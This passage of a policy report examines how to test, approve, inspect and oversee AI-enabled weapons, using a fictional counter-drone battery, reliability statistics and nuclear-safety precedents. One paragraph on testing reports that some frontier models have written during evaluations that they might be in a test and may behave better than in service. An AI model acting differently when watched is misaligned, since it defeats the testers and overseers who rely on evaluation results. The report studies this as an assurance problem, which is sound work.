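| Switch off a model in use | Run it on government-controlled computers that work without the supplier |
| Change a model in use | Accept only versions that government testers have signed |
| Build in unwanted behaviour | Test independently, and keep limits and stops outside the model |
| Refuse permission for some uses | Settle the terms before fielding, with no approvals during operations |
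| Stop supplying new versions | Keep the current version and a tested alternative from another supplier |

Removing the supplier's access also removes a possible safeguard, because a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault in a fielded model can no longer disable it and has to persuade the military to act. The contract should therefore name a duty officer who can receive the supplier's warning at any hour, and set a deadline for deciding whether to stop the weapons that use the model.

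## Testing, and how much it can prove

A government tester who signs a new version of the counter-drone battery's model vouches that the evidence supports using it. The strength of that evidence depends on the kind of test, the number of trials and how closely the trials match conditions at the base. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises test teams to combine several methods, because no single method gives enough evidence about an autonomous system.

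### From design analysis to service

| Evidence | What it can show about the battery | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the design | The release unit's logic never allows a shot while someone presses the stop button | Whether someone wired the button correctly |
| Component tests | How often the classifier mislabels recorded tracks | What the crew does with its alerts |
| Simulation | How the battery behaves in millions of scenarios, including ones too dangerous to stage | The effect of anything the simulator leaves out |
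| Live trials with real crews | Delays, misunderstandings and equipment faults | Rare failures |
| Trials against an opponent who adapts | Weaknesses that a team of known skill can find in a known time | That no other weaknesses exist |
| Monitoring in service | How performance changes in real use | A fault that has not yet had any effect |

For small parts such as the release unit, design analysis can include formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property in every possible state. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that such a proof applies to a description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. For example, a unit proven to block every shot above 300 metres could still allow one at 400 metres if its radar read 400 as 250.

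Component tests need data that the developer has never seen. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep a separate test set that shares no items with the training data and includes some examples unlike it. Testers may need about 100,000 harmless tracks to measure a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, because they need about 100 false alarms for that precision. The tracks also have to be distinct, since testers would learn little about other birds from 100,000 recordings of the same 200 geese. Even with enough data, technical measures of a model don't always match its performance in operations, as CNAS (2025) notes.

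Simulation can cover far more situations than live testing can. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, traffic and enemy action. Testers can also mix real and simulated parts. For example, they can disconnect the gun, add a simulated airliner to the real crew's screen, and see whether anyone stops the shot.

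In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests practical. The doubt now is whether the test equipment and the program that marks each result right or wrong are reliable. If that program takes its labels from the battery's own tracker, and the tracker swaps the identities of a drone and an airliner, the program will record a shot at the airliner as a success. Cummings warns that relying on simulation alone for weapons could lead to catastrophic oversights. Testers should therefore repeat some live trials in the simulator and check that the results agree.

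Live trials can build up gradually. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes running autonomy software first on something as simple as a foam hobby aircraft, then on a small drone and then on a modified fighter, before running it on the real platform. The main drawback of live trials is cost. At a hypothetical $20,000 a trial, 3,000 trials would cost $60 million.

An adaptive opponent finds weaknesses that random trials miss. If the battery has a blind spot that affects one approach in 100,000, a series of 3,000 random trials has only a 3% chance of including it, but an enemy who finds it can use it every time. A failure rate is therefore a poor summary of a trial in which a team plays the enemy. The test report should give the team's skill, its access to the model and how long it took to succeed. The Department of Defense's manual requires such adversarial trials, including attempts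 to poison the data, fool the model and extract information from it.

In service, the battery should produce about ten false alerts a month. At that rate, the monthly count would reach 20 or more by chance only about once in 24 years, so 20 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. If the true rate doubled, the count would reach 20 in about half of all months. This check works only if someone finds out afterwards what each track was.

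### Three divided by the number of trials

Suppose each trial has the same probability p of failure and the trials are independent. The chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers conventionally rule out any value of p that would give such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ. Taking logarithms gives np = 3.0, so

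p ≈ 3 / n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can claim a rate below one in 1,000. To claim a rate below one in a million, they need three million such trials. The table applies the formula to three of the battery's limits.

| Limit | Clean trials needed | How long that takes |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2 in 100 hostile drones get through | 150 | Six weeks of attacks at the usual rate |
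| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 cease-fire orders take effect late | 30,000 | 27 years at three tests a day, or 200 days if 50 identical batteries share the work |
| It fires at a crewed aircraft less than once in 1,000 years | 72 million passing aircraft | 3,000 years at one base, or 60 years at 50 bases |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to support a claimed failure rate of one in 1,000 from 3,000 to about 4,740. Developers will usually want to fix the fault and restart the test instead, which is reasonable, but repeated restarts can let a version pass by luck. If ten successive versions all fail once in 1,000 trials on average, each has a 5% chance of a clean run of 3,000, and there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The programme should report the abandoned runs along with the successful one.

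### Claims that no test programme can reach

In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli applied this kind of arithmetic to aircraft. They took a typical requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour flight. Testing such a system until it failed once would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

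They then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement, but data from six programs implied that finding the last fault that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have several teams write the same program separately, then take a vote among the versions' answers. This works well if the versions fail independently, but when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

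Testing also cannot show whether versions are independent enough. If two versions fail together once in ten million hours, testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a lower requirement or give up measuring such reliability by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini asked how much a failure-free test should raise an observer's confidence in software. An observer who starts with no relevant knowledge and sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds of another 1,000 without one. The observer can conclude from that test that the software will probably run for a million hours without a failure only if they more or less believed it beforehand.

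A developer's good record adds only modestly to confidence in a new system. If the developer's last eight projects all met their target, the same reasoning gives a 90% chance that the ninth will too. Littlewood and Strigini also give figures from tests of a real command and control system. As total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold, because the remaining faults were ones that rarely caused failures.

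### Stronger prior evidence, simpler parts, narrower use

These results limit what testing can prove on its own. Good evidence gathered before the tests can support a much stronger claim. Suppose engineers have analysed the release unit and judge it 90% likely to have no dangerous design fault. Suppose also that such a fault, if present, would cause one failure in 3,000 uses. That is about the worst case for this calculation, since tests would usually catch a more frequent fault. After 3,000 clean trials, the chance of failure on the next use is about one in 76,000. If the engineers had started at 10%, it would be about one in 3,900. Starting at 90% rather than 10% makes the claim from the same tests about 20 times stronger, but only if the engineers can justify the 90%.

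A reliability claim is easier to justify for a simple part. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which no one can claim a failure rate better than one in 10,000 demands for safety software. A reactor that needs more protection than that must get it from other mechanisms. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler similarly argue that aircraft designers should keep the number of interacting parts small enough to analyse.

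Narrower conditions of use also reduce the amount of testing needed. The release unit physically blocks shots at 1,900 of the 2,000 crewed aircraft that pass each month. If testers can show that the unit works, they need to test the rest of the battery only on the other 100. The number of clean passes required falls from 72 million to 3.6 million. Collecting them at one base would still take 3,000 years, because the relevant aircraft pass less often, but a simulator can produce 3.6 million varied encounters much more easily than 72 million.

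Littlewood and Strigini argue that the limit on what engineers can show about a system's reliability depends on the system and the evidence available for it, and they object to readers who attribute a fixed numerical limit to them. Engineers can justify a much stronger claim about a reactor trip system with a few lines of code than about a national air traffic network.

### Why AI strains the method

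The formula 3/n assumes that the trials represent real use. Suppose a classifier passes 3,000 trials in summer but makes a serious error once in every 50 tracks in snow, and snow covers the base for a quarter of the year. The test supports a claim that the error rate is at most one in 1,000, but the true yearly rate is at least one in 200. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues describe a less obvious version of this problem in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). Developers might train a model on data from many climates but test and adjust it only in Europe. The adjustments could make it perform worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

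Enemies make trials even less representative of real use, because they search for errors the weapon makes and keep exploiting the ones they find. The clean trials sampled conditions before that search began.

Updates can invalidate earlier results. If a new classifier arrives every month, each version encounters about 2,000 crewed aircraft before it is replaced. Even with a perfect record, direct experience of the current version cannot support a claim better than one in 667 per aircraft, and the requirement is one in 24 million. Testers can rerun the old test set to check that the new version still passes. They can also keep the evidence for unchanged parts, which is another practical advantage of a separate release unit.

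A general-purpose model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in service. Some frontier models have written during evaluations that they might be in a test, so a clean test record is weaker evidence for such a model than for a simple classifier.

### What the Pentagon's test documents demand

American test manuals set out what programmes must do, and guidebooks explain how, according to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. The main manual for AI, 5000.101, covers operational testing, which shows whether a system works when its users operate it. Besides the withheld data and adversarial trials, it requires testers to examine the model inside the complete system and with its operators. They must check whether users can predict what the system will do and react when it does something unexpected. The programme must also record which changes after fielding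 will trigger new tests.

Two guidebooks cover the earlier, developmental stage. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, because their outputs are hard to predict and a small change in the input can alter them. It recommends involving testers from the start of development and adding mathematical proofs where possible.

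None of these three documents gives a full procedure for testing a language model like Claude that helps a targeting staff choose targets, although the American military has used such a model in that role in war. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. The guidebook on AI-enabled systems leaves most testing of generative AI to future editions, and the guidebook on autonomous systems excludes decision aids that do not physically act.

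A newer instruction partly covers the gap. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that since September 2026 Pentagon organisations have had to verify an AI capability's performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them in use. A person must also approve any AI-written change to safety-critical functions. The instruction leaves each organisation to work out the risks of its own use. More changes may follow, since the *2025 Annual Report* from DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, announces an overhaul of test policy, guidance and manuals.

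### Cross-checks and standards for critical software

The Air Force has a stricter practice, nuclear safety cross-check analysis, for software in nuclear weapon systems. An organisation independent of the developer identifies the functions that could contribute to an unauthorised or accidental launch or detonation, then analyses and tests them for that risk. It also protects its own tools and results against tampering, in case someone is trying to sabotage the software.

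The cross-check is practical for other weapons because it doesn't have to show that the software does its whole job well. For example, an outside team could examine the battery's release unit only for ways to make it supply firing current without permission. The team could not check the classifier this way, because nobody can list the inputs that would make it mistake an aircraft for a drone.

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets requirements according to how serious a failure could be. At the highest of its five levels, developers have to meet 71 objectives. They must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and all code back to a requirement. They also have to show through testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The release unit has five conditions, so this takes six tests, one in which every condition allows the shot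 and five in which a single condition blocks it.

The standard gives no method for deriving a failure rate from this work. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its statement that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, sets numerical targets. At its highest level, a safety function that acts on demand must fail less than once in 10,000 demands, the same limit the battery has for late cease-fires. The standard strongly recommends statistical testing at that level, along with a list of good development practices. But in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that the standard's users still did not agree on what reliability they could claim for a system built with those practices.

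### Where tracing breaks down

One of the release unit's requirements is to block shots at anything above 300 metres. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the measured height with 300, and a tester can try 299 and 301. If someone deletes the line, the reviewer will see that no code implements the requirement.

Suppose the classifier is required to treat a flock of starlings as harmless. No line of its code refers to starlings, because whatever the model has learned about them is in its trained values. Measuring how much of the code the tests have run doesn't help either, because processing one picture can run nearly all of it and show almost nothing about how the classifier will handle the next.

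Developers can trace the requirement to data instead. They can show that the training set contains 4,000 flocks of starlings in different light, that the withheld set contains another 1,000, and that the model labelled 998 of those correctly. This is useful evidence of how the model behaves on a sample, but it does not prove that the model recognises starlings, since it might be responding to the dusk sky in which they usually flock.

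Aviation regulators are moving towards this approach. In its 2024 guidance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate and to show that their data represent them. The agency began consulting on its first detailed AI proposals in November 2025, when the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting ARP6983/ED-324, a joint process standard for machine learning in aircraft. Until such a standard is in force and has a record of use, a weapons programme cannot cite compliance with DO-178C as sufficient evidence for a learned model.

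### A safety case for the battery

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. British defence procurement has relied on safety cases for decades, and the Pentagon's guidebook on autonomous systems recommends them under the name "assurance cases".

The main claim about the battery is that, at this airbase and with this version of the software, it will fire at a crewed aircraft less than once in 1,000 years. The argument for this is that several barriers would all have to fail before it did so. The evidence here is invented.

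| Part of the argument | Evidence | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The release unit blocks shots at 1,900 of the 2,000 crewed aircraft a month | Proof of its logic, tests of all 32 combinations of conditions, calibration flights | The small radar misreads a height or speed |
| The classifier mislabels at most 1 in 1,000 of the other 100 | 100,000 withheld tracks | Few of those tracks are helicopters or light aircraft |
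| The transponder check misses at most 1 in 100 | Six months of traffic at the base | An aircraft in an emergency may have lost electrical power |
| The crew stops nine wrong engagements in ten | The crew caught 45 of 50 errors planted in exercises | The crew expected planted errors |
| The repaired tracker no longer swaps identities | 30 million simulated passes without a swap | The simulator omits a cause of swaps |

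If every figure is right, the battery will fire at a crewed aircraft about once in 830 years, so the claim fails. The base could route half of the low, slow aircraft elsewhere, which would lower the estimated rate to about once in 1,670 years.

The evidence about the crew is the weakest part of this safety case. The crew caught 45 of 50 planted errors, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 79% to 96%. At 79%, the battery would fire at a crewed aircraft once in about 790 years, even with half the traffic. If the crew instead caught 180 of 200, the lower figure would rise to about 85% and the average time between such firings to about 1,100 years. A few more weeks of exercises would therefore strengthen this safety case more than another million simulated passes.

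The case applies only to the use it describes. *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, similarly argues for accrediting each model for specific uses rather than certifying it as safe for government in general. The battery's case should be reopened for a new model, a different base or a change in local air traffic.

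Safety cases can also become paperwork that supports a decision already made. A British Nimrod patrol aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. In his official review in 2009, Charles Haddon-Cave found the document full of errors, and partly blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. A reviewer with no stake in the programme should try to refute the battery's safety case, starting with the right-hand column of the table.

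### Thirty days to field a new model

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that sets a much faster pace. The strategy directs the department's AI office to arrange with suppliers to give users the latest frontier models within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. It lists test and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The department also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

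The goal concerns general-purpose models, so it affects targeting staffs more than the battery's classifier. For a language model that helps to rank targets, testers can gather a fair amount in 30 days if they have prepared the tests beforehand:

- Automated tests are quick. At 30 seconds a question, 100 copies of the model can answer 100,000 stored questions in about eight hours.
- A hostile team can spend two weeks trying to mislead the model, for instance with false reports planted in its sources.
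- In a staff exercise, reviewers can check 600 recommendations in depth. If none contains a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate is one in 200.

Thirty days is too short to see how reviewers' habits change once they trust the model, or how an enemy adapts to it. It is also too short to find a serious error that occurs once in 10,000 recommendations, because ruling out such an error takes 30,000 careful reviews. At a headquarters that handles 1,000 targets a day, an error that rare would occur about every ten days.

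Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation defeats its own purpose, because operators learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has identified, and then work around it. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects, and that in May it increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models on its most secret networks from one to eight. If each of the eight releases a model every three months, testers will face 32 thirty-day deadlines a year.

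Critics sometimes underrate the case for fielding early. When the new model is better, delay means more errors. Suppose the old one makes five serious errors in 100 recommendations and the new one makes three. At 1,000 recommendations a day, waiting 90 days instead of 30 leaves the staff with 1,200 more errors to catch. Real use also tests the model under representative conditions, which test ranges lack. The strategy calls for operators' feedback within days and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, also favours repeated rounds of testing with continuing input from users.

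Learning in use requires people to notice errors and correct them before they do harm. An analyst who finds a wrong date in a summary can fix and report it, but a staff that strikes the wrong building may learn of the mistake weeks later, if at all. The 30-day goal is therefore reasonable for summaries but much harder to defend for target recommendations.

One way to meet the deadline for targeting is to run the new model alongside the old one on real cases, with its output hidden from the people who choose targets. Separate reviewers compare its recommendations with what analysts later establish. If each check takes half an hour, 20 reviewers working 12 hours a day could check 3,000 recommendations in just over six days. The model would be on the network and handling current intelligence within the 30 days, but no strike would depend on it until the reviewers had finished.

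## Staffing, approval, inspection and incident reporting

The battery's locks, limits and tests work only if someone can enforce them, and so does a rule that keeps a new model away from real targets until its reviewers have finished. People have to train the crew, sign for each version, inspect the unit and, if necessary, halt a deployment that everyone else wants. A busy unit tends to neglect any of these duties that isn't assigned to a named person.

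### Six duties and their owners

The table assigns the duties for the fictional counter-drone battery.

| Duty | Owner | What an inspector should be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Screen and train the crew | Battery commander | Each crew's certificate and its catch rate on planted errors |
| Approve each version before use | An official outside the developer's organisation | A signed approval naming the version, the base and the known faults |
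| Write the operating rules | Base commander | One current document on modes, limits and who may lift them |
| Inspect without warning | Inspectors who report to a higher headquarters | Findings, repairs and overdue repairs |
| Collect incident reports | A safety office with no power to punish | Near misses, and what changed because of them |
| Stop the deployment | A duty officer at headquarters, on call at any hour | The date of the last drill and how long the stop took |

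The battery's safety case depends on the crew stopping nine wrong engagements in ten. Suppose a crew earns its certificate by catching at least 18 of 20 wrong targets hidden in an exercise. A crew that catches 70% of errors on average would pass about 4% of the time, and one that catches 90% would pass about 68% of the time. Since about a third of good crews would fail, the commander has to allow retests. But a weak crew that tries 20 times has about an even chance of passing at least once, so the certificate should list every attempt.

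The approver has to be independent because developers want to deliver on time. The battery's first safety case predicted that it would fire on a crewed aircraft once in 830 years, more often than the limit of once in 1,000 years. A programme manager facing a delivery date might accept that, while an outside official could insist on rerouting the low, slow aircraft before approval. Outsiders know the equipment less well, so the approver needs engineers who do not work for the programme.

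Written rules settle questions that a crew would otherwise have to answer under pressure, such as who may lift the release unit's speed limit during an attack by jet-powered drones and who has to restore it afterwards.

A duty officer's order to stop a weapon should take effect at once and last until a more senior official lifts it in writing. If the officer has to persuade the programme manager first, the manager holds the real authority. Stopping an air-defence weapon leaves a base exposed, so the officer also needs milder options, such as going back to the previous model or requiring the crew to approve every shot.

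### Nuclear screening, safety studies and inspections

American nuclear forces have divided duties like these for decades. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014), last amended in 2021, requires that people, procedures, equipment, software, facilities and organisations be certified before nuclear operations begin.

Personnel reliability screening covers everyone who handles nuclear weapons or controls access to them. Supervisors and medical staff examine a candidate's clearance, health and record, and keep monitoring the person after they start work. Heavy drinking, money trouble or a new medicine can lead to suspension from nuclear duty.

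Because dangerous people are rare, most of the people such screening flags can be fit for duty, which is the same problem as with the battery's alerts in a quiet month. If 10 of 10,000 people are dangerous, and the screening catches nine of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest, about 200 of the 209 people it suspends are fit. Suspension therefore has to be temporary and harmless to a career, or supervisors will hesitate to use it and people will hide their problems. Full nuclear screening could not be justified for thousands of junior soldiers using an AI-enabled weapon, but the few people who can change its limits or load its software could reasonably go through something similar.

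Each armed service also runs safety study groups, which assess a weapon against the four surety standards throughout its life. Their members include people from the combatant commands, which would use the weapons, and from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a separate part of the Pentagon. If a command plans a significant change in how it would use a weapon, it must tell the group's chair, who considers whether a new study is needed. Every July, each service reports which of the groups' recommendations are still open. Both rules would suit the battery. Moving it to another base could undermine its safety case, and a yearly list of open recommendations would make an awkward finding harder to forget.

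Technical inspections cover every unit that stores, assembles, maintains or transports nuclear weapons. Commanders use the results to certify the unit, and the services need a waiver to leave more than 24 months between inspections. That interval is too long for a weapon whose AI model changes every month, because 24 versions could enter service between inspections.

For some faults, making inspections unannounced matters more than making them frequent. If a crew breaks a rule on one shift in ten, inspectors who announce their visits will probably never see it, while a single surprise visit has a 10% chance of catching it. Inspectors would need 22 surprise visits for a 90% chance. They could instead spend one morning examining the logs of 22 random shifts, as long as the crew cannot edit them. Visits are still necessary for faults that leave no record, such as a guard falling asleep.

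### Six warheads at Minot in 2007

On 29 August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota prepared to send old cruise missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana for retirement. Twelve missiles hung on two pylons, the racks that attach to a bomber's wings. All twelve should have carried dummy warheads, but the missiles on one pylon carried nuclear warheads. The airmen loaded both pylons onto a B-52, which stood overnight without the guards that nuclear weapons require. The plane flew to Louisiana the next morning, and nobody noticed the mistake until that evening, about 36 hours after the warheads had left storage.

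At least five checks should have caught the mistake. The crew in the storage building did not examine all the missiles, and neither the crew that towed them nor the crew that loaded them corrected this omission. The control centre did not compare the pylon with its records. Before take-off, the bomber's navigator inspected only the side with the dummies.

The five checks were not independent, which made it more likely that all of them would miss the same error. Everyone started out believing that the missiles held dummy warheads, and each person could assume that someone else had looked. A Defense Science Board review led by Larry Welch, a retired general, found that the Air Force's attention to its nuclear mission had declined over many years. Staff had also replaced the formal scheduling procedure with an informal one, and they stored live and dummy warheads in the same building.

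The Air Force relieved several commanders and withdrew the nuclear certification of more than 60 airmen. Punishment alone did not fix the unit, and in May 2008, nine months after the flight, Minot's bomber wing failed a nuclear inspection in which inspectors found one guard playing a game on a mobile phone. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads after a second mistake, in which the service had shipped missile parts to Taiwan. The Air Force also moved towards inspections at short or no notice, and in 2009 it put its bombers and long-range missiles under a new Global Strike Command.

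### Fifty missiles out of contact in 2010

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with 50 Minuteman missiles for most of an hour. Five underground launch centres share each group of 50 missiles, and their computers take turns querying the missiles over a common network. A circuit card in one centre's computer slipped out of place, so the computer transmitted at the wrong times and disrupted the others.

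The Air Force said the president could still have launched the missiles, because an airborne crew can send them commands by radio. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a critic of nuclear policy, pointed to the "never" half of the always/never requirement, because crews who cannot monitor their missiles cannot detect or cancel an unauthorised attempt to launch them.

The immediate remedy was to replace the faulty card and check the same part elsewhere. A wider investigation followed, and Blair wrote in 2017 that it had found the missiles vulnerable to a disabling cyberattack, a weakness nobody had recognised for years. If so, the most valuable result of the incident was the discovery of that weakness, which had little to do with the card. A unit that stopped investigating once the card was fixed would have missed it.

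### Whether good organisation can prevent accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning that small faults can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event sets off the next before anyone can step in. Perrow's main case was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the cooling it needed.

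Scott Sagan, a political scientist, applied the theory to American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test because none had ever detonated by accident. Sagan searched the archives for near misses and found many. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure on the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm. Because of faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm sounded there as an order to take off. Pilots of nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway until an officer drove out to stop them.

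Sagan also found that safeguards could create new dangers. In 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs was circling the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could check whether an apparent attack on the radar was real. A fire broke out in the cabin and the bomber crashed a few miles from the base. If a bomb had detonated and destroyed the radar, commanders could have taken the accident for a Soviet strike.

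The opposing view came largely from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that included Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin. They watched people at work on aircraft carriers, in air traffic control and at a nuclear power plant, all of which had few serious accidents given their risks. They attributed this to constant training, overlapping checks and leaders who put safety first. They also credited a habit of letting the people with the best knowledge decide in a crisis; even a junior sailor on a carrier's deck, for example, can stop a landing.

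Each side chose evidence that favours it. Perrow and Sagan looked for accidents and near misses, and the Berkeley group looked for organisations with good records. A near miss can support either view, since it shows that one safeguard almost failed and another held. The absence of an accidental nuclear detonation since 1945 doesn't resolve the disagreement either. By the 3/n rule, 81 years without one exclude only a rate above about 3.7% a year, or one in 27 years.

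Each of the two American incidents fits a different theory fairly well. Events at Minot unfolded slowly, and any of several people could have prevented the flight by looking at the missiles. Better training and leadership can fix that kind of failure. In Wyoming, one displaced card disrupted five centres through the network they shared, much as Perrow would expect, and more discipline among the launch crews would not have prevented it.

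For AI-enabled weapons, Perrow's argument is strongest where a shot follows a detection within seconds, or where an AI agent assigns tasks to many munitions at once. Designers can make such a system less tightly coupled with the shot limits and separate release circuit that the battery uses. The Berkeley group's methods suit the slower work around the weapon, such as loading software, checking target files and changing crews. Those methods take years to establish, and carriers can usually suspend flying in peacetime when something looks wrong. A unit fighting a war with new drones and newly trained crews has not had those years and cannot pause operations as easily.

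### Reporting without punishment

The high-reliability literature often repeats a story about a sailor on an American carrier who lost a tool on the flight deck and reported it. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the ship diverted its aircraft to bases on land until the crew found it. The next day the ship's officers praised the sailor at a ceremony on deck.

Incident reports become much more useful as people report a larger share of incidents. For example, if the same fault causes five near misses a year across 50 batteries, and the safety office needs at least two reports to recognise a pattern, it will miss the pattern if people report only one of the five.

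| Chance that a crew reports a near miss | Office gets at least one report in a year | Office gets at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 8% |
| 60% | 99% | 91% |

Civil aviation has shown how to make people more likely to report mistakes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Such protection should cover honest mistakes but not deliberate violations, and a death still requires a separate investigation.

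Fear of mistakes later contributed to cheating in the American missile force. In 2014 the Air Force found that about 90 launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had taken part in cheating on proficiency tests, or had known of it and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores for promotion. Commanders therefore learned little from the excellent results about what the crews knew. A battery commander who punishes crews for the errors they miss in exercises could soon face the same problem.

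In addition to the crew's account, a useful incident report on an AI-enabled weapon should include the model version, the sensor data, the mode the weapon was in, every alert, and the time of each human action. The weapon can save all of this data automatically when someone presses the stop button.

### Who signs under Directive 3000.09

The main American approval procedure for autonomous weapons is the senior review in Directive 3000.09. The Department of Defense requires this review before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve before fielding.

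Before development, the three officials check the design, the test plans, the risk to people and objects that are not targets, and a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they check that tests and training have shown that commanders can exercise human judgement, that operators can switch functions on and off, and that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. A working group of lawyers, testers and military staff advises them.

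The review is fairly independent, because the armed services usually develop the weapons and none of the three officials works for a service. But the acquisition official has an interest in buying weapons quickly. The director of operational testing has a representative in the working group but does not sign. The review would be stronger if the director had to sign a statement of what the tests had and had not established.

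Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft, or bases with people on them, by intercepting sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles and drones;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against such objects;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

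The fictional battery would probably be exempt from senior review because it defends an occupied airbase against drones and its crew can stop it. The programme would have to record the reason before development and again before fielding, and the ordinary rules on testing, safety and legal review would still apply. But no senior official would have to review the battery, even though its first fault tree predicted a shot at a crewed aircraft every four years. The exemption depends on how the commander intends to use the battery, so it would need the review if the commander moved it to an unoccupied fuel depot.

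The exemption makes sense for a ship's gun with a long record against missiles, but less so for a new weapon that relies on machine learning and operates near civilian aircraft. The Pentagon could narrow the exemption to exclude such weapons, but the current pressure is to speed up approval. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memo meant to reform lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

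A weapon that has passed the review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not define "substantially", so a programme whose model changes every month will often have to decide whether a change qualifies. It could set its own trigger, such as any change that raises the false-alarm rate on the withheld test set by a fifth or more.

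When there is an urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the procedure. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the directive's general duties on testing and human judgement still apply. The directive sets no time limit on the waiver. Section 1061 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, as reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. The notice must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. The weapon could already be in use by the time the committees receive the notice.

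Outsiders cannot judge how strict the reviews are. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on any particular weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) found that the department still had said little about which weapons the reviews had covered. Secrecy about a weapon's performance is reasonable, but the Pentagon could publish the yearly number of approvals, refusals and waivers without helping an enemy much. If there were never any refusals, outsiders would at least have a reason to ask whether the reviews are strict enough.

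### The overdue update

The White House ordered an update to the directive on 5 June 2026, to be completed within 90 days, by 3 September. The Department of War's official list of directives, *DoW Issuances*, still showed the January 2023 version on 13 August, and no new version appears to have been public by early December. Even if the Pentagon has issued one privately, the 2023 procedure is the latest that a programme or an inspector can cite in public.

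The order also requires a yearly review. Horowitz described the earlier practice to Breaking Defense as an obligation to reissue, update or cancel directives every ten years. Yearly review suits a technology that changes this fast, but a programme that takes five years to develop a weapon could face five sets of rules. The update should specify which version applies to a weapon already in development.

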